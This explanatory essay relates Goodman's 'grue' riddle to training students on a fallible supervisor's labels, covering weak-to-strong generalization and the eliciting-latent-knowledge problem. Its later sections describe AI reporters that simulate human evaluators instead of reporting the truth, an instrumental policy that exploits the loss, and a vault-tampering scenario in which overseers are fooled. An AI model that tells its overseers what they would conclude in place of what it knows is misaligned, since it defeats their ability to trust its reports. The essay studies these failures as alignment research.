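# Goodman's new riddle of induction and learning from fallible labels

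## Weak supervision and the new riddle of induction

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which patterns in past observations support predictions. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) published a first version in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946) and the best-known version, the example of the "grue" emeralds, in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Machine learning has a similar problem. Engineers often train a model on answers from a person or another model that makes mistakes, and they hope the trained model will learn the correct answers but not the mistakes.

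### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels attached to a set of examples. A label might be "spam" for an email, or "yes" for a question about a paragraph. The supervisor is the person or model that provides the labels, some of which are wrong, and the student is the model that trains on them. Traditionally, people have supervised models much less capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse case, in which the student is more capable than the supervisor. They had future systems in mind. If a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, its human supervisors may be unable to tell whether the code does what they wanted or is safe to run.

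Their experiment puts a small language model in the place of the human. First, the experimenters take a small pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of text) and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task, with correct answers. This model, the supervisor, then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong. Second, they fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. Third, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task when its training data has no errors. The experimenters hide the correct answers to the test questions from the student and use them only to score it.

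If the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. To measure how much, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

In an invented example, the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 72%, and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. Matching the ceiling would give a PGR of 100%, and doing worse than the supervisor would give a negative one. A student that reproduced every one of its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of zero, but a zero does not prove imitation, because a student can also reach 60% accuracy by making different mistakes. When the gap is small, a slight change in accuracy changes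 the PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, one percentage point of accuracy moves the PGR by 50 percentage points.

It is not obvious that a student should ever score above zero. Training rewards agreement with the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so the most literal outcome is a copy of the supervisor. A learner might average away random mistakes, but a weak model tends to fail on particular kinds of question, which creates a pattern that a strong student could learn. Burns and colleagues nonetheless had a reason for optimism, which their students' scores partly supported. A large pretrained model probably already represents what matters to the task. For instance, a model that can write complicated code should have some grasp of whether the code follows its instructions. If so, the supervisor's labels need only point to an ability that the student already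 has.

They also point to two ways in which their setup may be easier than the case it models. First, future models will probably have detailed representations of how humans behave, which would make "answer as a human would" an easy rule to learn, whereas the students in the experiment may have had no existing representation of how a small language model errs. Second, the students' pretraining text came from humans who could do the tasks well, so the right answers were in some sense already familiar to them. There may be no such text for abilities beyond the human level.

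### Why a learner needs an inductive bias

Labels alone never determine what a learner will do with a new input. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and a learner has labels for seven of them. A rule assigns an answer to each of the ten questions, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. The seven labels eliminate all but 2³ = 8. All eight fit the training data, and on each of the three remaining questions, four give "yes" and four give "no". An eighth label would settle one of those questions, but the rules still left would split evenly on each of the other two.

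A learner that answers the remaining questions must therefore favour some of the surviving rules over others, and its inductive bias is whatever makes it do so. The term is neutral here. A program that fits straight lines, for example, has an inductive bias because it draws one line through two points, although infinitely many curves pass through them. Without some such preference, it could only report the two points back. In a neural network, the preference comes from several sources, including the network's structure, the method of adjusting it and whatever it learned in earlier training. Nobody writes this preference down as a rule, which makes it hard to inspect. It may also change from one generation of models to the next. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman models could have different kinds of inductive biases from the models they tested.

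So every learner has a preference, and learners with different preferences will draw different conclusions from the same data. People were asking whether anything justifies such a preference long before machine learning existed.

### Hume's problem and what Goodman made of it

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies using cases we have observed to draw conclusions about cases we have not. Bread has nourished people so far, and we expect it to nourish them tomorrow. Logic does not guarantee that it will, since it is not contradictory to suppose that bread will stop being nourishing. The general success of such inferences in the past does not justify them either, because concluding that they will keep working is another inference from observed to unobserved cases, which assumes what is in question. Hume concluded that no argument can justify induction without circularity.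 He thought people make these inferences out of custom or habit, and he did not suggest that they could or should stop.

Goodman thought that Hume was basically right but that philosophers had drawn the wrong lesson from him. As Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, deduction is in the same position as induction. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, but we can do little more to justify the rules than point out that they agree with the deductions we accept. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion nobody will accept, and we reject a deduction if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. Goodman considered this circle virtuous and thought induction needed no other kind of justification. The remaining task was to state the rules of good induction, as logicians had done for deduction.

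Instances support some generalizations but not others of the same grammatical form, which is a problem for the obvious rule that a generalization gains support from its instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates this with two of his examples. Finding that a piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in the room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The copper generalization is lawlike, meaning that its instances support it and that it applies to cases that might have arisen but did not. If the spoon in your hand had been copper, it would have conducted electricity, but if another man had walked into the room, we couldn't infer that he was a third son.

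Hume said that we form habits when we observe regularities. But past observations contain far more regularities than anyone forms habits about, and his account does not pick out the ones we extend to new cases. Goodman called this extension "projecting", and a predicate is projectible if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases. The new riddle is to determine which predicates are projectible, and Goodman considered it the real problem left over from Hume's.

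Goodman's first illustration, in 1946, used marbles. Someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day (8 May 1945), and every marble is red. We expect the hundredth to be red too. Goodman then defined a predicate "S" that applies to any marble drawn by VE day that is red, and to any marble drawn later that is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S. If instances support generalizations regardless of the predicate, the hundredth marble should also be S, and therefore not red. Goodman aimed the example at the formal theories of confirmation that Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others had just published, under which the evidence supported both predictions equally.

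Another example in *A Query on Confirmation* shows numerically how the degree of confirmation can depend on the vocabulary used to describe the same observations and prediction. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, we would presumably be very confident that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. If we describe the evidence toss by toss, the calculation uses the frequencies of the two colours, two thirds for non-red and one third for red. The predicted sequence then gets 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15%. If we instead describe the evidence as thirty-two groups of three, each with the pattern non-red, non-red, red, the prediction gets the maximum degree of confirmation, 1.

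Goodman argued that including more of the facts, in this case the order of the tosses, does not make the second description better. If the ninety-six colours had come in a completely irregular order, we could still describe the whole run as one instance of an elaborate pattern, and by the same reckoning the prediction that the next ninety-six balls would repeat it exactly would also get the maximum. Including everything does not help, since a full record would contain the date of each toss, which no future toss could match. We leave out some features of the past when we predict, and in Goodman's view nobody had yet formulated how we choose them.

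### Grue

The famous version of the riddle concerns emeralds and uses the word "grue", which Goodman defines relative to some future time t. Something examined before t is grue if and only if it is green, and anything else is grue if and only if it is blue. A green emerald that a jeweller examines before t is therefore grue, and so is a blue emerald that nobody examines before t.

Popular accounts often define "grue" as "green before t and blue afterwards". Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, points out that this is not the original definition and that some proposed solutions work only against the altered one. On the altered definition, a grue emerald changes colour at t, so one could object that emeralds do not suddenly change colour. Goodman's grue emeralds never change colour. If all emeralds are grue in his sense, the ones examined before t are green and stay green, the rest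 are blue and always have been, and the division between them happens to fall where the examining stopped.

Suppose that t has not yet arrived and that a gemologist has examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green. For each one she has written "this emerald is green" in her notebook. She could just as truly have written "this emerald is grue", because an emerald examined before t is grue exactly when it is green. If the green entries support "all emeralds are green", then by the same rule the grue entries should support "all emeralds are grue". Yet the first generalization implies that any emerald still unexamined at t is green, while the second implies that it is blue.

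The definition could use "red", "colourless" or "worth less than a pebble" instead of "blue". Each resulting predicate applies to every emerald in the notebook, and projecting it leads to the conclusion that the emeralds not examined before t are red, colourless or worth less than a pebble. A rule that lets every predicate gain support from its instances therefore lets the notebook support any prediction about those emeralds, so it gives no guidance. The same problem arose with the ten questions above, where eight rules fit the labels, except that here infinitely many rules fit the evidence.

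### Bleen, and Carnap's proposal

Most people's first objection is that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a time. Goodman's answer brings in a second invented predicate. "Bleen" applies to things examined before t just in case they are blue, and to other things just in case they are green. The four predicates then fit together as follows:

| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
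| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

English speakers start with "green" and "blue" and need the time t to define "grue" and "bleen". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need t to define "green", since a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. To them, "green" would seem contrived because its definition mentions a time. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so the objection that "grue" mentions a time counts against it only for someone who has already decided to start from "green".

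Carnap, the most prominent philosopher Goodman had criticized, published a more careful form of the objection in 1947. He sorted properties by whether expressing them requires naming a particular thing, place or time. "Blue" is purely qualitative, because it names nothing in particular. "Is identical with this marble" is purely positional, and "is red and is not this marble" is mixed. Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative predicates are projectible and purely positional ones are not, and he left the mixed ones for further investigation. "Grue", as English speakers define it, is mixed, so restricting induction to purely qualitative predicates would allow "green" and exclude "grue".

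This version rules out more predicates. Goodman had already shown in 1946 that a troublesome predicate need not mention time. An example is "S", defined as "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100". Every marble except the hundredth is S exactly when it is red, and the hundredth is S only if it is not red. A ban on references to time would allow this predicate, but Carnap's test excludes it because the definition names a particular marble.

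But the test's result depends on the choice of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman answered that "grue" is positional in a language whose basic words are "green" and "blue", but "green" is positional in one whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen". The two languages match in every feature of grammar and meaning that a formal criterion could use. The 1940s theories had met the same difficulty when they tried to separate the rival predicates. They required a language's basic predicates to be logically independent, so "red" and the marble predicate "S" could not both be basic in one language. Goodman replied that a language with "S" alone is just as admissible as one with "red" alone, and in the "S" language the ninety-nine red marbles support the prediction that the next one will not be red.

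Carnap could escape by holding that some properties are simple regardless of language. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, argues that Carnap's first response to Goodman rested on such a view, which is surprising given his well-known hostility to metaphysics. The view would give him the distinction he needed, but it requires a claim about the world that no analysis of language can establish.

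Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in how people apply the words. Anyone with normal eyesight can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue they must also know whether they are examining it before or after t. Redefining "green" in terms of "grue" does not remove this asymmetry. But the asymmetry is in observers like us, and we need a further argument to get from what human eyes detect easily to the colour of emeralds that nobody has examined. Goodman's own solution also depends on the people who make the predictions, since he favours "green" for its entrenchment, its long record of use in past predictions.

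A student that trains on a weaker supervisor's labels is in much the same position as the gemologist. The truth concept is the rule that gives every input its correct label, and the supervisor concept is the rule that gives every input the label the supervisor would give, mistakes included. The two rules agree on the inputs that the supervisor gets right, as "green" and "grue" agree about every emerald examined before t. They disagree on the rest, where the student's inductive bias will lead it toward one rule or the other. One can then ask about the truth concept what Goodman asked about "green", which is whether there is any reason to project it apart from the fact that a certain kind of learner tends to.

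## How the same labels fit both the truth and the supervisor's errors

Suppose a supervisor checks additions. She reads statements such as "23 + 45 = 68" and labels each one "yes" or "no" depending on whether she thinks it is correct. But she never carries, so she works out 27 + 45 as 62. She therefore rejects the correct statement "27 + 45 = 72" and accepts the incorrect "27 + 45 = 62".

A student trained on the supervisor's labels could learn ordinary addition (the truth concept) or addition without carrying (the supervisor concept). The statement "27 + 45 = 72" is a separating case, meaning that the two concepts label it differently. The supervisor's competence region is the set of inputs she labels correctly. It contains every statement about a sum that needs no carrying and some statements about sums that do, such as "27 + 45 = 90", which she correctly rejects.

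### Defining each concept from the other

For any statement, let y be the correct label and s the supervisor's label, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let e be 1 if the supervisor is wrong about the statement and 0 if she is right. Then:

s = y XOR e

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula means that her label is the correct one when e is 0 and the opposite one when e is 1. For "27 + 45 = 72", y is 1 and e is 1, so s is 0. Flipping a label twice restores it, so we can also go the other way:

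y = s XOR e

Whether we start with the correct labels or the supervisor's, we can define the other set by flipping the labels wherever the supervisor errs. "Green" and "grue" are related in the same way. Among things that are either green or blue, let green be 1 for the green ones and 0 for the blue ones, and let u be 1 for anything that nobody examines before t and 0 for everything else. Then grue = green XOR u, and green = grue XOR u.

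| Emeralds | Labels |
|---|---|
| green | y, the correct label |
| grue | s, the supervisor's label |
| not examined before t | e = 1, the supervisor is wrong |
| examined before t | e = 0, within the competence region |

Defining the supervisor concept takes a list of the supervisor's mistakes, but this doesn't show that the concept is contrived, because a person who started from it would need the same list to define the truth. Goodman made the same kind of reply about "grue". The supervisor concept may not even look contrived, since "never carry" is an easier instruction than the one children learn at school.

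The XOR formula works only for two labels. If a question has four possible answers, knowing that the supervisor is wrong does not tell us which wrong answer she gave. We can keep the symmetry by numbering the answers 0 to 3 and letting e be the number of steps her answer is past the correct one, with 0 following 3. Then s = y + e and y = s − e. The error term now needs four values instead of two, because she can be wrong in three ways on each question.

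### Training without separating cases

Suppose the engineers use only sums that require no carrying. Every label is then correct, and both ordinary addition and addition without carrying fit all the labels. The gemologist is in the same position before t, when every emerald she has examined is both green and grue.

Probability theory gives the same result. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. Within the competence region, both concepts predict the same label, so each label multiplies the odds by 1. A student that favoured addition without carrying at the start will favour it just as strongly after a million such labels.

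In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for AI systems that answer questions. In one example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. The engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. A model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict do equally well in training, but their predictions differ on the harder code.

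In the general setting that Friedl and colleagues study, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that always answers with that best guess. They assume that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. They also assume that the training method does not favor any of the systems that get the most reward in training over the others. Under these assumptions, they prove that training may produce the evaluation simulator, even though every evaluation in training was correct.

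The theorem doesn't give a probability that this will happen. The assumption of indifference also matters because it removes the inductive bias that a real training method would have, so the theorem leaves open whether ordinary training leads to the truth. If it does, the reason must be something other than the rewards.

### Training with separating cases

Now suppose the engineers include sums with carrying, and the supervisor gets some of them wrong. The supervisor concept still matches every label, but ordinary addition does not.

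Label errors in the training data make the problem worse than it is with grue. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman considers a hypothesis for projection only if it has some positive instances, no known counterexamples and some cases still to examine. Before t, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions, so he can compare their predicates' records of past projections. But if the hypothesis is "the label is always what ordinary addition gives", a single training example with a wrong sum as its label is a counterexample. Goodman's rule then eliminates the truth concept before he can compare records.

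The truth concept can still fit the labels if the student combines it with a theory of error. "The labels follow ordinary addition, except that the supervisor forgets to carry" has no counterexamples, but neither do many other combinations. If any of ten labels may be wrong, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of correct answers. For each set, exactly one pattern of mistakes would have produced the ten labels, so all 1,024 truth-and-error pairs fit perfectly. In the earlier example of the ten questions, each label halved the number of possible rules, but when labels can be wrong, all ten together eliminate none of them.

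Assuming that mistakes are rare reduces the number of pairs. If at most two of the ten labels are wrong, there is 1 pair with no mistakes, 10 with one and 45 with two, for a total of 56. But we cannot confirm this assumption from the labels. If six of the ten statements are separating cases, the correct pair is not among the 56.

A student could instead treat mistakes as random noise, for example by assuming that each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. A rule then gives a probability of 0.9 to each label it matches and 0.1 to each label it does not. On a separating case, the supervisor concept matches the label and the truth concept does not, so the label favours the supervisor concept by 9 to 1. Ten separating cases favour it by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

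For the truth concept to remain the more probable of the two, the student must have favoured it by more than that before it saw any labels. It is convenient to measure such a preference in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Since log₂(9¹⁰) is about 31.7, the student's initial preference for the truth must be greater than 31.7 bits. The amount depends heavily on how much noise the student assumes:

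| Assumed error rate | Odds for the supervisor concept from one separating case | Odds from ten | Preference for the truth needed to offset ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 66.3 bits |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 31.7 bits |
| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | about 58 to 1 | 5.8 bits |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | none |

A student that assumes a lot of noise needs a weaker preference, but it also learns less from the correct labels. If it assumes half the labels are wrong, it learns nothing from them, because a label as likely to be wrong as right contains no information.

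The supervisor's mistakes in this example are not random, so a student that assumes random noise has the wrong theory of error. If the student instead assumes that she forgets to carry, the truth concept predicts every label as well as the supervisor concept does, and the 9-to-1 penalty disappears. Two difficulties remain. First, "addition works without carrying, and the supervisor is always right" predicts the same labels, so the student needs something besides the labels to choose the right pair. Second, the training still rewards agreement with the labels, so a student that has worked out both the correct answer and the supervisor's mistake will score best by giving the supervisor's answer.

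Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" system is an evaluation simulator. This follows largely from the definition, so it doesn't predict that training on flawed labels must fail. A system is robustly capable if it gets the most reward possible under every change in its circumstances, and the reward depends on matching the evaluator. A system that corrected the evaluator's mistakes would lose reward, so it would not be robustly capable. Neither were the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments that did better than their supervisors. The theorem identifies which systems would get the most reward, and how closely a real student approaches them is an empirical question.

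### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

More labels from the same supervisor will not favor the truth concept over the supervisor concept. Labels from her competence region leave the odds unchanged, because both concepts predict the same labels there. Any labels from separating cases, where she errs, add evidence for the supervisor concept.

At an assumed error rate of 10%, each separating case adds about 3.17 bits in favour of the supervisor concept. A student with a 100-bit preference for the truth could therefore tolerate at most 31 separating cases. If 1% of the labels in a training set of 100,000 are separating cases, those 1,000 cases add about 3,170 bits. If the proportion of mistakes stays the same, a large enough training set will outweigh any fixed preference.

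The supervisor forgets to carry every time, so having her label everything several times and taking a majority vote would leave her errors in place. If her mistakes were random slips, the vote would remove most of them.

It would help to add labels from a source that is right where the supervisor is wrong. If the engineers checked "27 + 45 = 72" with a calculator and added the correct label, that label would favour the truth concept by 9 to 1. Such a source is easy to find for addition, but it may not exist for questions that no human can answer reliably.

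### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the people who train it cannot check all its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, presents the problem through a story about a guarded diamond.

The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it for them. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. The system searches through many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to humans.

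Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let someone steal it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The video may be identical in both cases, and the actions may be too complicated for a human to follow. But to predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must have somehow accounted for the tampering. This information, which humans want but can't get from the video, is the predictor's latent knowledge.

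Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train it is on human answers about easy scenarios, in which a weak AI operates the machinery and humans can tell exactly what happened. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that humans cannot follow.

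"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. In its example, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the points where the diamond is and reports that location, such as the vault or a robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a human would conclude, so it would say that the diamond is safe whenever a human watching the video would think so.

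Both reporters answer every easy question correctly. If the humans make no mistakes in labelling, the two have the same loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. If they do, the human simulator copies their mistakes and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. The addition example has the same two cases, with the direct translator corresponding to the truth concept and the human simulator to the supervisor concept.

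The direct translator does not match the truth concept exactly, because it reports what the predictor has worked out, and the predictor can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system that has enough information to guess correctly. If the predictor falls short of that and is wrong, a solution to ELK would give us an honest report of its mistaken belief.

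Christiano had drawn a similar contrast earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined training an AI to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The intended policy is to answer honestly and as well as it can. The instrumental policy is to give whatever answer gets a low loss. If the training rewards predicting human answers, this amounts to human simulation, but the term also covers exploiting the weaknesses of any other loss function. Christiano argued that training might lead to the instrumental policy because the training data may contain predictable mistakes, and because a system that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions. He also reported that many machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected to find a way to get sufficiently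 capable models to learn the intended policy.

A commenter on that post pointed out that even correct labels can favour imitation. A correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, and predicting which wording a person would choose requires a good model of that person. Christiano agreed that this needed fixing and suggested penalizing an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. The 2021 report lists this among other ways to handle imperfect data, such as training an AI critic to point out how a human's judgement might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. Christiano and colleagues expected such methods to work reasonably well. They also argued that if training favoured the direct translator on perfect data, it would probably still do so on data with a few mistakes. They therefore spent most of the report on the case without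 mistakes, where the two reporters tie.

### Better supervisors

One way to distinguish the truth from the original human observer's errors is to get correct labels for some cases that would fool that observer. Christiano and colleagues examine three ways to get such labels, and for each they describe a bad reporter that training could still produce.

The first proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer may never think of that one, and a reporter that simulates the observer would then give a wrong answer. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough human who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still fail if an AI used a weakness that depended on physics unknown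 to any human.

The natural response is to improve human understanding, for instance with AI assistants that do scientific research and explain the results. A reporter could then simulate a human who has this knowledge, and would fail only where the predictor has learned something that humans cannot work out even with such help. Christiano and colleagues think there could be many such cases, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it to people.

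The last proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is to search directly for the change in a human's picture of the world that would most improve that human's predictions. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". A human who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond.

All three proposals enlarge the competence region, so in practice the reporter will make fewer mistakes. But each time, a new supervisor concept, the answers the improved supervisor would give, fits the larger set of labels. Similarly, if t passes and the next emerald is green, that refutes the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but we can define another "grue" with a later date that fits every emerald so far.

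Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough and that training must also favour the direct translator in some other way. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win a prize by dealing with all the counterexamples published so far. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

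One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is happening in the world. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos are identical, while the direct translator can still distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one. But a reporter could also vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations a human would consider possible.

Another proposal was to penalize sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the video doesn't show it being put in place. The human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the tenth attempt hardly differs from the ninth. The direct translator answers "stolen" both times. But the penalty depends on measuring how similar two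 situations are, most obviously by comparing the predictor's internal states. If the predictor stores its information as something like a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly, even though the situation it describes is very different. The direct translator's answers would then change suddenly too, and it would also be penalized.

These counterexamples don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe any plausible situation in which it failed, however unlikely. A method they rejected might still work on every model anyone builds.

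### Where the parallel with grue ends

The formula is the same for emeralds and labels, but one difference is that an unexamined emerald cannot be both green and grue. If it is green, anyone who projected "grue" has made a false prediction. With labels, the supervisor concept can correctly predict the supervisor's next label while the truth concept correctly predicts the next correct answer. A student that learns the supervisor concept is therefore right about the labels, but it has learned to predict something other than what its engineers wanted.

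The boundary between the two concepts is also harder to find. Anyone with a calendar can tell whether t has passed, and the date does not depend on the colour of any emerald, but e depends on the correct answer. If the supervisor knew exactly where she was wrong, she could recover the truth by flipping those yes-or-no labels.

Engineers can sometimes test whether a student has learned the truth or the supervisor's errors. In Goodman's riddle, green and grue differ only for emeralds that nobody examines before t, so nobody can check those cases before t. With fallible labels, the cases where the supervisor's answer differs from the truth already exist. Where someone knows the correct answers, a tester can score the student against them, as Burns and colleagues did.

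The human simulator, the rival to the truth, is also much less strange than grue. Christiano and colleagues mention a rule that does resemble grue, "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'". They set it aside because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging complicated rules to eliminate it. They do not expect those methods to eliminate the human simulator, because "answer as a person would" is a pattern that already exists in the world and that a model may have good reason to learn. An argument that excluded only arbitrary predicates like "grue" would therefore not rule out the human simulator.

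## Entrenchment as the ground for the preference

Goodman answers the new riddle by saying that we should project "green" because people have projected it many times before, while hardly anyone has projected "grue". Most philosophers have found this too slight to count as a solution. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that the theory should be taken more seriously, although he ultimately uses Goodman's own arguments against it. If Goodman is right, a preference for the truth concept may need no justification beyond the history of how people have made predictions. A pretrained student has learned from an enormous written sample of that history.

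### Goodman's rule

Goodman's rule applies to hypotheses of the form "all As are B". He first discards any hypothesis that has no positive instances, has a known counterexample or has no cases left to examine. In his terms, a hypothesis must be supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Once the gemologist has looked at every stone in a drawer, "all the emeralds in this drawer are green" is exhausted and no longer predicts anything, though it may well be true.

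Many of the remaining hypotheses make conflicting predictions about the same unexamined thing. Goodman settles these conflicts by comparing how well entrenched the hypotheses' predicates are. A hypothesis overrides its rival if one of its two predicates is much better entrenched than the rival's predicate in the same position, and the other is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" differ only in their second predicate, and "green" is much better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

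The choice between two hypotheses can also depend on how entrenched their first predicates are. An "emeruby" is an emerald examined before t or a ruby not examined before t. Every emeruby examined before t is green, but "all emerubies are green" implies that rubies not examined before t are green too, which conflicts with "all rubies are red". "Green" and "red" are similarly entrenched, but "ruby" is much more entrenched than "emeruby", so "all rubies are red" is the preferred hypothesis.

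Goodman revised the rule in 1970 with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler. In the revised version, a hypothesis cannot override a rival if it conflicts with a still better entrenched hypothesis. When two hypotheses conflict and nothing overrides either, neither is projectible, and we have to wait for an observation that refutes one.

Strictly speaking, a word's record belongs to the class of things it picks out, so a new word coined for exactly the green things immediately has the whole record of "green". Goodman calls entrenchment from this record earned. A rule that relied on earned entrenchment alone would work against new ideas, since a class that nobody has discussed before has no record. He therefore lets a predicate also inherit entrenchment from a parent, which is a predicate that applies to the class as a whole. Perhaps nobody has ever made a prediction about the marbles in bag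 B, but people have made predictions about bagfuls of marbles, and the contents of bag B are a bagful of marbles. Inherited entrenchment counts only when two predicates have earned about the same amount, so a well-entrenched parent cannot make up for "grue" having earned much less than "green".

### Overhypotheses

Goodman also uses bags of marbles to explain how one hypothesis can support another. In his example, we have emptied several bags from a stack, and each contained marbles of a single colour, red in some bags and blue in others. We then draw one red marble from a new bag, B. One marble is normally poor evidence about a whole bag, but here we would be fairly confident that the rest are red.

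Our confidence comes from the hypothesis that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman calls this an overhypothesis of "all the marbles in bag B are red", because each of its predicates is a parent of the corresponding predicate in the narrower hypothesis. "Bag in the stack" applies to the contents of B, and "uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things. If the earlier bags had held mixtures, we could have inferred much less from the same red marble.

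In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) used this idea to explain how people might acquire some of their inductive biases. A hierarchical Bayesian model assigns probabilities at more than one level, for example to claims about a particular bag and to claims about bags in general. Each observation can change the probabilities at both levels.

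In an invented example, a learner starts with even odds between two general claims. The first is that each bag is entirely red or entirely blue, with equal chances, and the second is that each marble is red or blue with equal chances, whatever else is in its bag. The learner draws four marbles from each of five bags, and the four always match. A matching set has a probability of 1 under the first claim and 1/8 under the second, so the odds for the first are now 8⁵ to 1, or 32,768 to 1. After the learner draws one red marble from a sixth bag, the probability that the next is also red is above 99.99%. Without the first five bags, it would have been 75%.

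Real categories are rarely all or nothing, so a fuller model puts the variation on a scale. Let α be small when the marbles within each bag mostly match, and large when every bag holds about the same mixture. If half the marbles in the stack are red, then after one red marble from a new bag the probability that the next is red is:

(1 + α/2) ÷ (1 + α)

This is about 95% when α is 0.1 and about 55% when α is 10. The learner estimates α from the earlier bags and so learns how much to conclude from a single marble.

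Kemp and colleagues apply the approach to the shape bias, children's tendency to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape. A child who has noticed that cups resemble one another in shape, and that balls do too, can learn from one example what a new noun applies to. Kemp and colleagues also model how a learner might group categories into broader kinds, such as objects and substances. A pretrained student could acquire overhypotheses about labels in a similar way. If its training text contained many collections of questions with correct answers, it might infer from a few labels on a new task that these answers are correct too, but it might take the same labels to be one person's opinions if the text contained many collections of that kind.

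But the evidence for an overhypothesis depends on vocabulary too. Let "rue" apply to marbles drawn before t if they are red and to other marbles if they are blue, and let "bled" apply to marbles drawn before t if they are blue and to other marbles if they are red. The bags we emptied before t fit both the overhypothesis that every bag is uniform in colour and the overhypothesis that every bag is entirely rue or entirely bled. The two give different predictions for any bag that we start emptying before t and finish afterwards. Goodman would choose between them by entrenchment. Kemp and colleagues hold that some overhypotheses must be innate. Their models let evidence from many tasks shape a learner's preference on the next one, but the learner must start with some preference at the top level.

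### Agreement as justification

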